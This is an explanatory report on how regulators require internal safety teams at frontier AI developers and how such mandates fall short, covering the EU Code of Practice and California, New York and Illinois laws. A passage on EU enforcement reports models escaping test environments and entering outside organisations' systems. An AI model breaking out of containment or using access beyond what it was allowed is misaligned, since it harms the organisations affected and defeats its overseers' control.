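# Mandated internal safety teams at AI developers and their implementation gaps

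## What a mandated safety function is and where it can fall short

A mandated safety function is a person, team or committee that an outside authority requires a company to have working on safety. Governments have long required factories and banks to have them. Some laws, industry codes and state-backed pledges now call for them at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Does requiring an AI company to have a safety team produce one that matters?

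The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what companies do under it. For example, a developer might give an existing manager a second title, or hire a capable team but exclude it from the meeting where executives decide whether to release a model. The gap matters most when safety is expensive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that the leading developers' safety frameworks (their published policies on assessing and limiting severe risks) contained commitments to pause development if safeguards fell short. A pause would cost so much that the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

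### Why regulators require internal structures

Regulators often require a specific technology or procedure, such as a guard on a machine, or a specific result, such as emissions below a set limit. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another approach, in which the regulator requires firms to plan for a public goal and write their own internal rules, but leaves the technical choices to the firms.

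American meat inspection shows the appeal of having companies design their own safety controls. For decades, federal inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which are poor ways to detect microbes. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The plants choose the limits and methods. The US workplace safety regulator had taken the same approach to hazardous chemicals in 1992, eight years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

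Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation suits industries in which firms differ greatly and regulators struggle to monitor the social results. AI development meets both conditions. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) called fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and argued for management-based rules instead. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a Society for Risk Analysis press release on their article, gives the variety of AI as the reason. Dangerous capabilities can also appear unpredictably as developers scale models up, and no testing programme covers all of them. A legislature can still require a company to employ people who look for danger in a model, even if it cannot define a safe one.

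Enforcement faces the same difficulty, because outsiders who cannot measure how safe a model is will also struggle to tell a working safety team from an idle one. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged that such strategies can bring positive results, but that these are probably not large or reliable enough for the strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Pollution is far easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, so AI regulators have little reason to expect better results.

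### The four main forms

The simplest mandated safety function is a single named officer responsible for safety. Regulators, staff and directors then know whom to contact, and other executives find it harder to say that safety was someone else's job. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advised AI companies against splitting ultimate responsibility for risk among several executives, because that dilutes it. But one person cannot test a large model alone, and an officer's influence depends on rank, budget and reporting line, since one who reports to the head of product, for example, has to persuade the person with the most reason to release the product.

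A specialist team has the skills to run evaluations (tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws), try to break a model's safeguards and work on repairs. It needs time, computing power and access to the model, which other managers usually control. The team's findings are not binding unless the company has decided in advance how it will respond to a bad result. The people who build a model also often run the evaluations during training, and Schuett warns that they may play down a worrying result without noticing.

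Committees bring together people who would otherwise work apart. In workplace safety, the members are usually workers and managers, who review hazards and accidents. At an AI developer, they may be executives, researchers or outside experts. A committee can weigh a safety objection against a launch date and, if its charter gives it a vote, make the decision. But it meets only periodically and relies on the information others give it. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), which offers a proposition to test and no measurements, lists advisory committees without a veto as a typical form of symbolic AI governance.

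Internal auditors are independent of the activities they check, and they report to the board of directors on whether the company's controls work. The board's non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Auditors can also act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They do not build safeguards, and when they find a fault, the board still has to act on it. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

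Auditors of AI developers also have little time between model releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and of governance, such as who may approve or stop a release. Findings about the model go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain. Governance findings cost less and stay current longer, but they give no direct evidence of what a model can do. The paper puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would take place about once every three releases.

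### The three lines model

Large companies often have several of these functions and usually divide the work using the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The model separates the people who take risks, the people who monitor those risks and the people who check both groups.

When a developer is about to release a model, the research and product managers who built it form the first of three lines of risk management. As part of their job, they test the model, add safeguards and answer for the outcome. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff form the second line, which supplies expertise but also monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and reports on the other two to the board. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI similarly separates responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring,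 and assurance.

Technical safety teams fit awkwardly into this scheme. They have much of the expertise that a second line needs, but Schuett observed in 2022 that they rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management, and on balance he advised against giving them that role. A law that asks only for "a safety team" could therefore produce a group of researchers who do good technical work but never challenge a release.

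The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, for instance, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk.

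Critics of the model point to its failures in finance, where first-line staff earned rewards for profit and took risks accordingly. Second-line staff were not independent enough of the first line and often lacked the skill to challenge its decisions. The second line may also fail to realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. With three groups in charge, each can assume that another has caught the problem.

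### Three strengths of requirement

A legal duty to appoint an officer, committee or audit function is the most demanding kind of requirement. Leaving the post empty is itself a breach, and an inspector can quickly verify the appointment. For example, the European Banking Authority's guidelines call for banks to have an internal audit function.

A duty to publish how the company governs itself requires less than a duty to maintain a safety function. The developer must describe its arrangements, for example in a safety framework, but largely decides what they are. A company with a thin safety structure could comply by describing it accurately. Any pressure to improve then comes from investors, journalists and, above all, employees, who can compare the document with what they see at work.

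Voluntary pledges backed by a government or state-linked body have the least legal force. Sixteen companies agreed to one such set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Companies keep such pledges to protect their reputation and their relations with the state. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research that found widespread partial compliance with the commitments AI firms made to the White House, and reporting that took the form of marketing. Still, a pledge to a ministry whose goodwill a company depends on may change more than a statute that nobody enforces.

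### Five stages from text to result

Any requirement, strong or weak, has to pass through five stages before it makes anyone safer. The table shows the typical failure at each stage, with an invented example that follows 100 covered firms. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real companies.

| Stage | Typical failure | Share of firms that pass (invented) | Firms left |
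|---|---|---|---|
| Written into law | Wording so vague that a title on an organisation chart satisfies it | All covered firms | 100 |
| Post filled | The post stays empty, or a busy manager takes it as a second title | 80% | 80 |
| Resources given | Too few staff, too little time, no access to models | 60% | 48 |
| Authority given | The function can advise but cannot delay a release or reach the board | 50% | 24 |
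| Effect on safety | The function works as designed but misses the risks that matter | 50% | 12 |

A regulator who counted appointments would report 80% compliance, although only 12 of 100 firms had become safer. The shares multiply (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12), so moderate losses at each stage leave few safer firms. If inspectors forced every firm to fill the post and the other shares held, the number of safer firms would rise from 12 to 15. If they instead raised the share of firms that grant real authority from half to three quarters, it would rise to 18. The estimate of 15 is probably too high, because a firm that appoints someone only under threat is less likely than the others to give that person a budget or a say in decisions.

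Companies do not always fail in this order. For example, an officer with a veto but no staff has authority without resources. Some of the 12 firms would also have built a good team without the law. If five would have, the mandate's effect is seven firms. To separate the two groups, researchers need comparable firms that the mandate did not cover. A randomised experiment with safety committees in Bangladeshi garment factories is useful because it provides this kind of comparison.

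### Symbolic compliance

A company can create a post and then ignore it without acting in bad faith. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society expects them, and that these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Where the expected structure clashes with efficient work, organisations keep both and loosen the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid inspections that would expose the difference. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. The staff may still be sincere and work hard to keep things running.

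Symbolic compliance is decoupling in response to a mandate. The company creates the required post or document without changing how it makes decisions. Companies are more tempted to do this when outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are harder to discredit. A frontier model falls between the two, because anyone with access can test its everyday behaviour, but its rarest and worst failures may not appear in any test.

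The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced the same legal process in American employers' responses to the Civil Rights Act. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a summary of her work, Edelman's 1992 article identified three features of a law that leave companies to work out compliance for themselves: ambiguous terms, a focus on procedure and weak enforcement. The Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers created new offices and positions, and others copied the arrangements that survived legal challenge. In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors showed how courts could come to accept an internal grievance procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, even if it did little to reduce discrimination. Regulated companies can thus shape the standard that judges later apply to them. A law that required AI developers to have an "adequate" safety function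 would invite the same process.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* argues that if producing a visible sign of safety costs a company less than reducing harm, and the enforcer can verify only the sign, the company will tend to produce the sign. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) uses a distinction from organisation theory between policy-practice decoupling, where a company does not follow its own policy, and means-ends decoupling, where it follows the policy faithfully but the policy does little for its stated purpose. Public scrutiny makes the first look like a moral failure, which pushes companies towards the second. Disclosure rules may therefore expose an unfilled post or a powerless committee but miss a busy, well-funded team that works on the wrong problems.

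*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work and found that the work had become more professional and routine, while training remained limited and organisational support uneven. In terms of the five stages, companies have filled posts faster than they have provided the resources for them. The review is better evidence on obstacles than on results, since 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

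Offices that begin as symbols can also become established. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might become effective. An older study, *Strength of a Weak State*, offers part of an answer. It followed the offices that American employers created in response to federal employment rules. Employers kept adopting them even after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement, because middle managers had come to defend them as good for loyalty and productivity rather than as a way to comply with the law. An AI safety team could likewise survive by making itself useful to the product, but lose its reason to object to a release.

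## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) regulates the most capable AI models through its AI Act. In July 2025 it published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter calls for developers to divide responsibility for severe risks among directors, executives and auditors. The duties behind the Code bind every developer with a sufficiently capable model on the European market, whether or not it signs, but signing affects how the regulator checks a company.

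### How the Act and the Code fit together

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission, a model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Act relatively vague on how to do this.

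Article 55 mentions no safety officer, team or committee. The Act comes closest in recital 114, an explanatory passage that gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk management. The Code supplies the detail in Commitment 8, which covers internal roles and cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 as its legal basis. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 1,600 written submissions to draw on.

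In the Commission's view, the Code creates no obligations of its own and only helps companies meet those they already have. A signatory would therefore not break the law merely by leaving a risk officer's post empty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would have to show that the company was failing to assess and reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Following the Code does not guarantee safety from prosecution either. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

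Companies that sign the Code gain mostly convenience and predictability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for companies that follow the Code will focus on whether they keep to it. Other companies have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer that rejects the Code may therefore still have to explain how its risk roles differ from those in Commitment 8.

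Signatories can opt out of a chapter, but they then lose these benefits for the duties it covers. They can also withdraw from the code entirely at any time.

The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

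### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

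Meta refused to sign the Code. Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats, dates its announcement to 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. Meta had still not signed three days before enforcement began, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

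The safety chapter affects fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests, because it is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories. By September, eight of them, none a major developer, were no longer on the list, and one new company had joined.

### Four responsibilities

Under Measure 8.1, signatories define who manages systemic risk at every level of the organisation, dividing the work into four responsibilities. Those responsible for oversight supervise the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. Risk owners manage the risks themselves and lead the response to a serious incident. Support and monitoring staff help the owners with that work and also check it. Those responsible for assurance report to the board, or to another independent body, on whether the process is adequate.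 Ownership corresponds to the first line of the three lines model, support and monitoring to the second, assurance to the third, and oversight to the board's role above them.

Companies may allocate the four responsibilities to suit their own structure. Those that want more certainty can meet all of the conditions in the middle column below, and they are then presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 unless there is reason to think otherwise. Smaller firms can rely on the lighter conditions in the last column.

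| Responsibility | Condition for the presumption | Lighter condition for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member may hold the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product, with managers below them responsible for parts of it | None |
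| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or another core activity that may create systemic risk | At least one executive has the task |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, backed by an internal audit function or equivalent, and by outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the process, for example by approving the regular review of the safety framework |

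Making the head of research an owner of risk means that the person who wants to release the model also answers for the harm it does, and cannot treat safety as another department's problem. But the same person has an incentive to play down a bad test result. The drafters therefore kept support and monitoring separate from research and product. This is the only place in Commitment 8 where they expressly bar an executive from holding two particular jobs.

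The bar excludes only executives who run activities that may create systemic risk, so a general counsel or finance director could also serve as risk officer. Such a person would be independent of research but might have neither the time nor the technical knowledge to challenge it. The appointment would look correct on an organisation chart, but the company could still be asked whether it was appropriate to the risk, since that qualification applies to the whole presumption.

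The lighter rule covers small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies, two EU categories based on staff numbers and finances. It does not repeat the ban on combining risk monitoring with research, so the head of research at a small developer could arguably do both. That is understandable in a company with five executives, but the threshold for systemic risk depends on computing power, and a company with few employees can still train a dangerous model.

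### A worked example

Corvane, a hypothetical developer, has 2,000 employees and sells a coding model in the EU. Its board sets up a committee of three outside directors to oversee risk. The heads of research and product, who both sit on the executive committee, are responsible for managing the risks. The head of research delegates cyber risk to the manager who trains the coding model.

A chief risk officer on the same executive committee handles support and monitoring, with 30 staff who test models for dangerous capabilities and write the risk assessments. The head of internal audit provides assurance with a staff of four auditors, can hire an outside firm, and reports to the board's risk committee. Corvane meets every condition for the presumption.

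Suppose a new version of the model turns out to be much better at finding exploitable software flaws. The training manager adds a filter to block dangerous requests. The head of research is satisfied and wants to release the model in three weeks. The risk officer's staff get past the filter in two days, and the risk officer tells the executive committee that the assessment does not support a release. The head of research disagrees, and the directors on the risk committee hear both arguments. The auditors can check whether the test results match what the directors were told.

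A few months later the risk officer resigns, and the chief executive gives the title to the head of research, who knows the models best. The organisation chart still lists someone for each of the four responsibilities, but the executive in charge of monitoring now also runs research, so Corvane no longer meets the condition for support and monitoring. Because the presumption depends on meeting all of the conditions, Corvane loses it for the whole of Measure 8.1, even though the board committee and the auditors are still in place.

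The change is larger in practice than in law, because the 30 testers now report to the person who sets the release date. If a finding gets past that person, the head of research decides how much it matters and what the directors hear about it. Internal audit may uncover the disagreement, but if it reviews model testing once a year, it could easily do so after the release.

Corvane may not have broken its commitment, because the presumption is only one way to satisfy Measure 8.1. The company could argue that it has defined its responsibilities clearly and in a way that suits its structure. That argument would be hard to win, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Corvane could also move the title to its general counsel, which would take little effort and probably restore the presumption formally, but the testers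 would still have a manager who cannot judge their results.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 covers resources, where many mandates falter. Under it, a signatory's management bodies oversee the resources given to people with assigned responsibilities, which must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Safety tests on a large model run on the same expensive chips that the company could use to train its next model or serve customers, so a team with a generous salary budget may still lack the computing power to do its work.

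The measure sets no minimum for any of these resources. They have to be "appropriate for the systemic risks", and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. The AI Office can ask to see a signatory's records of its processes and key decisions on risk, and a refusal to fund a set of tests could reasonably count as such a decision. Without a benchmark, officials would find it hard to say that 30 testers were too few, except in an extreme case or after an accident.

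Under Measure 8.3, companies should promote a healthy risk culture. In the measure's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about systemic risk. Pay and other incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risk are independent enough to do so without bias. The examples also include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

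Two of the examples are more useful than the rest for detecting symbolic compliance. One is that anonymous surveys find staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so. The other is that staff use the internal reporting channels and managers act on the reports. Corvane could write a whistleblower policy in an afternoon, but it would have more trouble getting a good survey result from 30 testers who had just lost an argument with their manager. These are only examples of indicators, though, and a signatory can promote a healthy culture without running a survey.

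Commitment 8 is weakest on authority, because it does not give the risk officer, the auditors or the board committee a veto over a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises another part of the Code, in which signatories agree to base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. Commitment 8 leaves the company to settle who makes that decision and what happens when the risk officer and the head of research disagree. At Corvane, the original risk officer could object and make sure that directors heard the objection, but the executives could still have released the model unless the company's own rules prohibited it.

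### Where the wording gives companies room

Commitment 8 repeatedly uses the phrase "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company cannot justify a weak arrangement by saying it was cheaper. It is still hard to prove that an arrangement is inadequate, because nobody has established how many testers or auditors a given model requires, and a company that knows its model far better than the regulator does will usually have the more detailed argument.

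The phrase "if available" is a bigger concession, because Measure 8.1 includes internal and external assurance providers among the levels that share responsibility only if the company has them. A developer with no internal audit function could satisfy the basic text without creating one, as long as somebody gave the board some form of internal assurance. The presumption requires more than this, an audit function "or equivalent", but the Code does not define what an equivalent must preserve, such as the auditors' independence.

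Flexibility is justified because a fixed organisational chart might force a company to replace an effective independent council with a less effective board committee. The drafters also say that achieving equal or better safety by more efficient methods deserves recognition. But a company can use the same freedom to describe whatever structure it already has. It can also fulfil Measure 8.1 without the presumption, decline to sign the Code or withdraw its signature later. None of these options removes its duties under Article 55, but they mean that the AI Office may have to argue about an unusual structure case by case instead of checking it against a list.

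### What signatories have shown in public

Each signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

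A summary can be accurate and still reveal very little. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation group METR wrote for an invented developer, has a full chapter on risk responsibility, covering roles, resources, culture and readiness for incidents. Its summary describes the roles in a single sentence, which states that the framework clearly allocates them from oversight through to assurance. Almost any large company could publish that sentence, including Corvane after it merged the two jobs. METR says it does not consider the template state-of-the-art.

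The AI Office has not publicly confirmed that any signatory meets Commitment 8. Outside groups have compared companies' practices with the Code, but the early comparisons cannot show what signing changed. In the month the Code appeared, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared industry practice with the Code's safety measures. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measures 8.1 and 8.2. The versions it used date from April to September 2025, and those of Anthropic and OpenAI are older than the Code.

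When it signed the Code, Anthropic described the frameworks that the Code requires as building on its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. It later wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, and presents much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. This continuity may mean that Anthropic already had much of what the Code asks for, or that the Code is worded loosely enough to accommodate what companies were already doing.

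### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal measures for cases in which discussion is not enough.

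It nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the safety requests had gone to about ten companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as confirming that these included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

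The written requests reportedly covered the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The allocation of responsibilities was not a reported subject, though a broad question about safety could have covered it. The Office also opened a whistleblower channel. This may prove more valuable for Commitment 8 than the written requests, because an employee can report that a risk officer has no influence, something a company is unlikely to volunteer.

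Two sets of accidents in the summer of 2026 were a more serious test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces the Anthropic incidents to a testing partner, Irregular, which mistakenly left the model with a real internet connection instead of a simulated one.

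The European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI two requests for information each and had their replies by 24 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

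Investigators in any proceedings could naturally examine Commitment 8, since both companies signed the Code and the accidents happened during testing. They could ask which executive owned the risk of a model escaping from a test, who was supposed to monitor the precautions, and whether that person could have stopped the work. The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts some research activities, although Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

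The AI Office has limited capacity for such detailed work. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In November, several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, warned EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for the means to verify those declarations, such as claims about computing power and test results.

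Claims about authority inside a company are harder to verify than either. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises for certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. For the models themselves, it lists document requests and technical evaluations. An hour of interviews with the 30 testers would probably show whether Corvane's risk officer could delay a release, which documents and evaluations would not readily reveal.

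## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, but none of these laws requires a company to appoint a safety officer. That requirement appeared in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and in the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025. Legislators in both states later chose to require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks of their own design instead. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which will examine whether senior staff have real power over safety.

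The laws cover nearly the same companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a framework, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue does not have to, however capable its model.

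### How legislators dropped the named role

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the most demanding of these measures, but it was vetoed. It would have required a developer to adopt a written safety protocol before training a covered model and to make sure that staff followed it, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Those personnel would have monitored and reported on how employees and contractors carried out the protocol.

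SB 1047 included two annual checks on whether the role was more than a title. An outside auditor would assess the company's "designation and empowerment" of the senior personnel, and the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign a statement describing how they had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed. Of the five stages, the bill covered filling the post and giving it authority, but it set no staffing or budget level.

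Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. The next bill, SB 53, took what a California Legislature analysis called an "extremely light-touch approach" based on transparency. A draft from mid-2025 still required annual outside audits but allowed time for the young AI auditing industry to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 does not require developers to undergo these audits or designate senior personnel.

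New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost the same provisions in stages. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the Senate bill introduced in March 2025, included the senior role, whistleblower protections and an annual audit of the role's empowerment. Legislators had removed the audit and the whistleblower section by the time the bill passed in June, but they kept the senior role. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of that text in a database of AI laws, shows that a developer's safety protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

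Hochul had already agreed with legislators to bring the act closer to California's law, as the law firm DLA Piper reported at the time in *The RAISE Act* (2025). The amendment replaced the whole article. In the Assembly's version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the nearest equivalent is a duty to describe "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which is identical to the wording in SB 53. Hochul signed the Senate's version, S8828, on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary of the signed bill by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the same governance duty.

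The amendment also moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The December text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March 2026. New York's duty to designate senior personnel may therefore technically have been in force for eight days.

| Text | Senior role | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection | Main civil penalty, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, 2024 (vetoed) | Required | Yearly, including the role's power | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical risks | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat |
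| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | Required | Yearly, including the role's power | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical risks | 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models, then 15% |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | None | None | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | Required | None | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
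| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | None | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) as signed, July 2026 | Not required, but auditors assess it | Yearly from 2028 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | $1 million, then $3 million |

The March 2026 amendment weakened New York's law less than the change of wording suggests. The December text did not define "senior" or give the senior personnel a budget, access to models or a say in releases. It also allowed them to run product development, which the EU's code forbids for the executive who monitors risk. A company could have complied by adding the role to its general counsel's job description. Legislators had already removed the more useful provision nine months earlier, a yearly check on whether these people had any power.

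However, the amendment removed the December act's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An executive responsible for compliance could have cited that ban in an argument over a launch date. After the amendment, the executive could cite only the company's own framework.

### A framework that binds until the company changes it

Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must also cover internal governance, the ninth subject, but it does not have to name any officer, team or committee.

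A developer chooses what its framework contains, but the state can enforce it. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the EU example, could write in its framework that the chief risk officer must approve every release in writing. If the chief executive then released a model over the risk officer's objection, California's attorney general could sue. Corvane could instead write that "senior leaders review the results of safety tests before release", which would let the chief executive overrule the risk officer without violating the framework. Both versions might describe the company's usual practice, but the first creates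 more legal risk, so Corvane's lawyers would have good reason to recommend the second.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, although Morrison Foerster treats the framework duties in the two states as identical. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. An official in New York could argue that a single sentence about senior leaders is not detailed.

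Developers can also change the promises in their frameworks without approval or advance notice. Both states require a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, to publish the new version and a justification. Corvane could drop the requirement for its risk officer's approval, release the model the next day and publish the change nearly a month later. The attorney general might argue that the published version binds the company until the new one appears, but neither statute settles the point.

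Corvane would still have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, summarizing its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. A careful reader might notice that the risk officer's approval was missing. Having to publicly justify amending the framework would also put real pressure on Corvane, since staff, journalists and rival companies would read the justification. That pressure would be much weaker if the framework was vague from the start, because Corvane would then have nothing to amend.

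Corvane can make some important changes without amending its public framework. If the framework mentions a chief risk officer but does not require the officer to be independent of research, Corvane can again give the title to its head of research, and the framework will remain accurate.

### New York's contact persons

New York requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, naming a first, second and third point of contact. These contacts are responsible for receiving questions about the act from the office and other public bodies. SB 315 has the same requirement.

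A point of contact answers letters from the government, which a lawyer or public affairs manager could do without ever seeing a test result. The contacts are not safety officers, because they have no duty to monitor the framework, no right to information about the models and no part in release decisions. If Corvane's risk officer resigned, its three contacts could go on replying to the state as before.

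A developer must renew its statement every two years and whenever the information in it changes materially, and the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. No similar duty applies when the head of safety leaves, so the state may find out about a missing contact sooner than about a missing head of safety.

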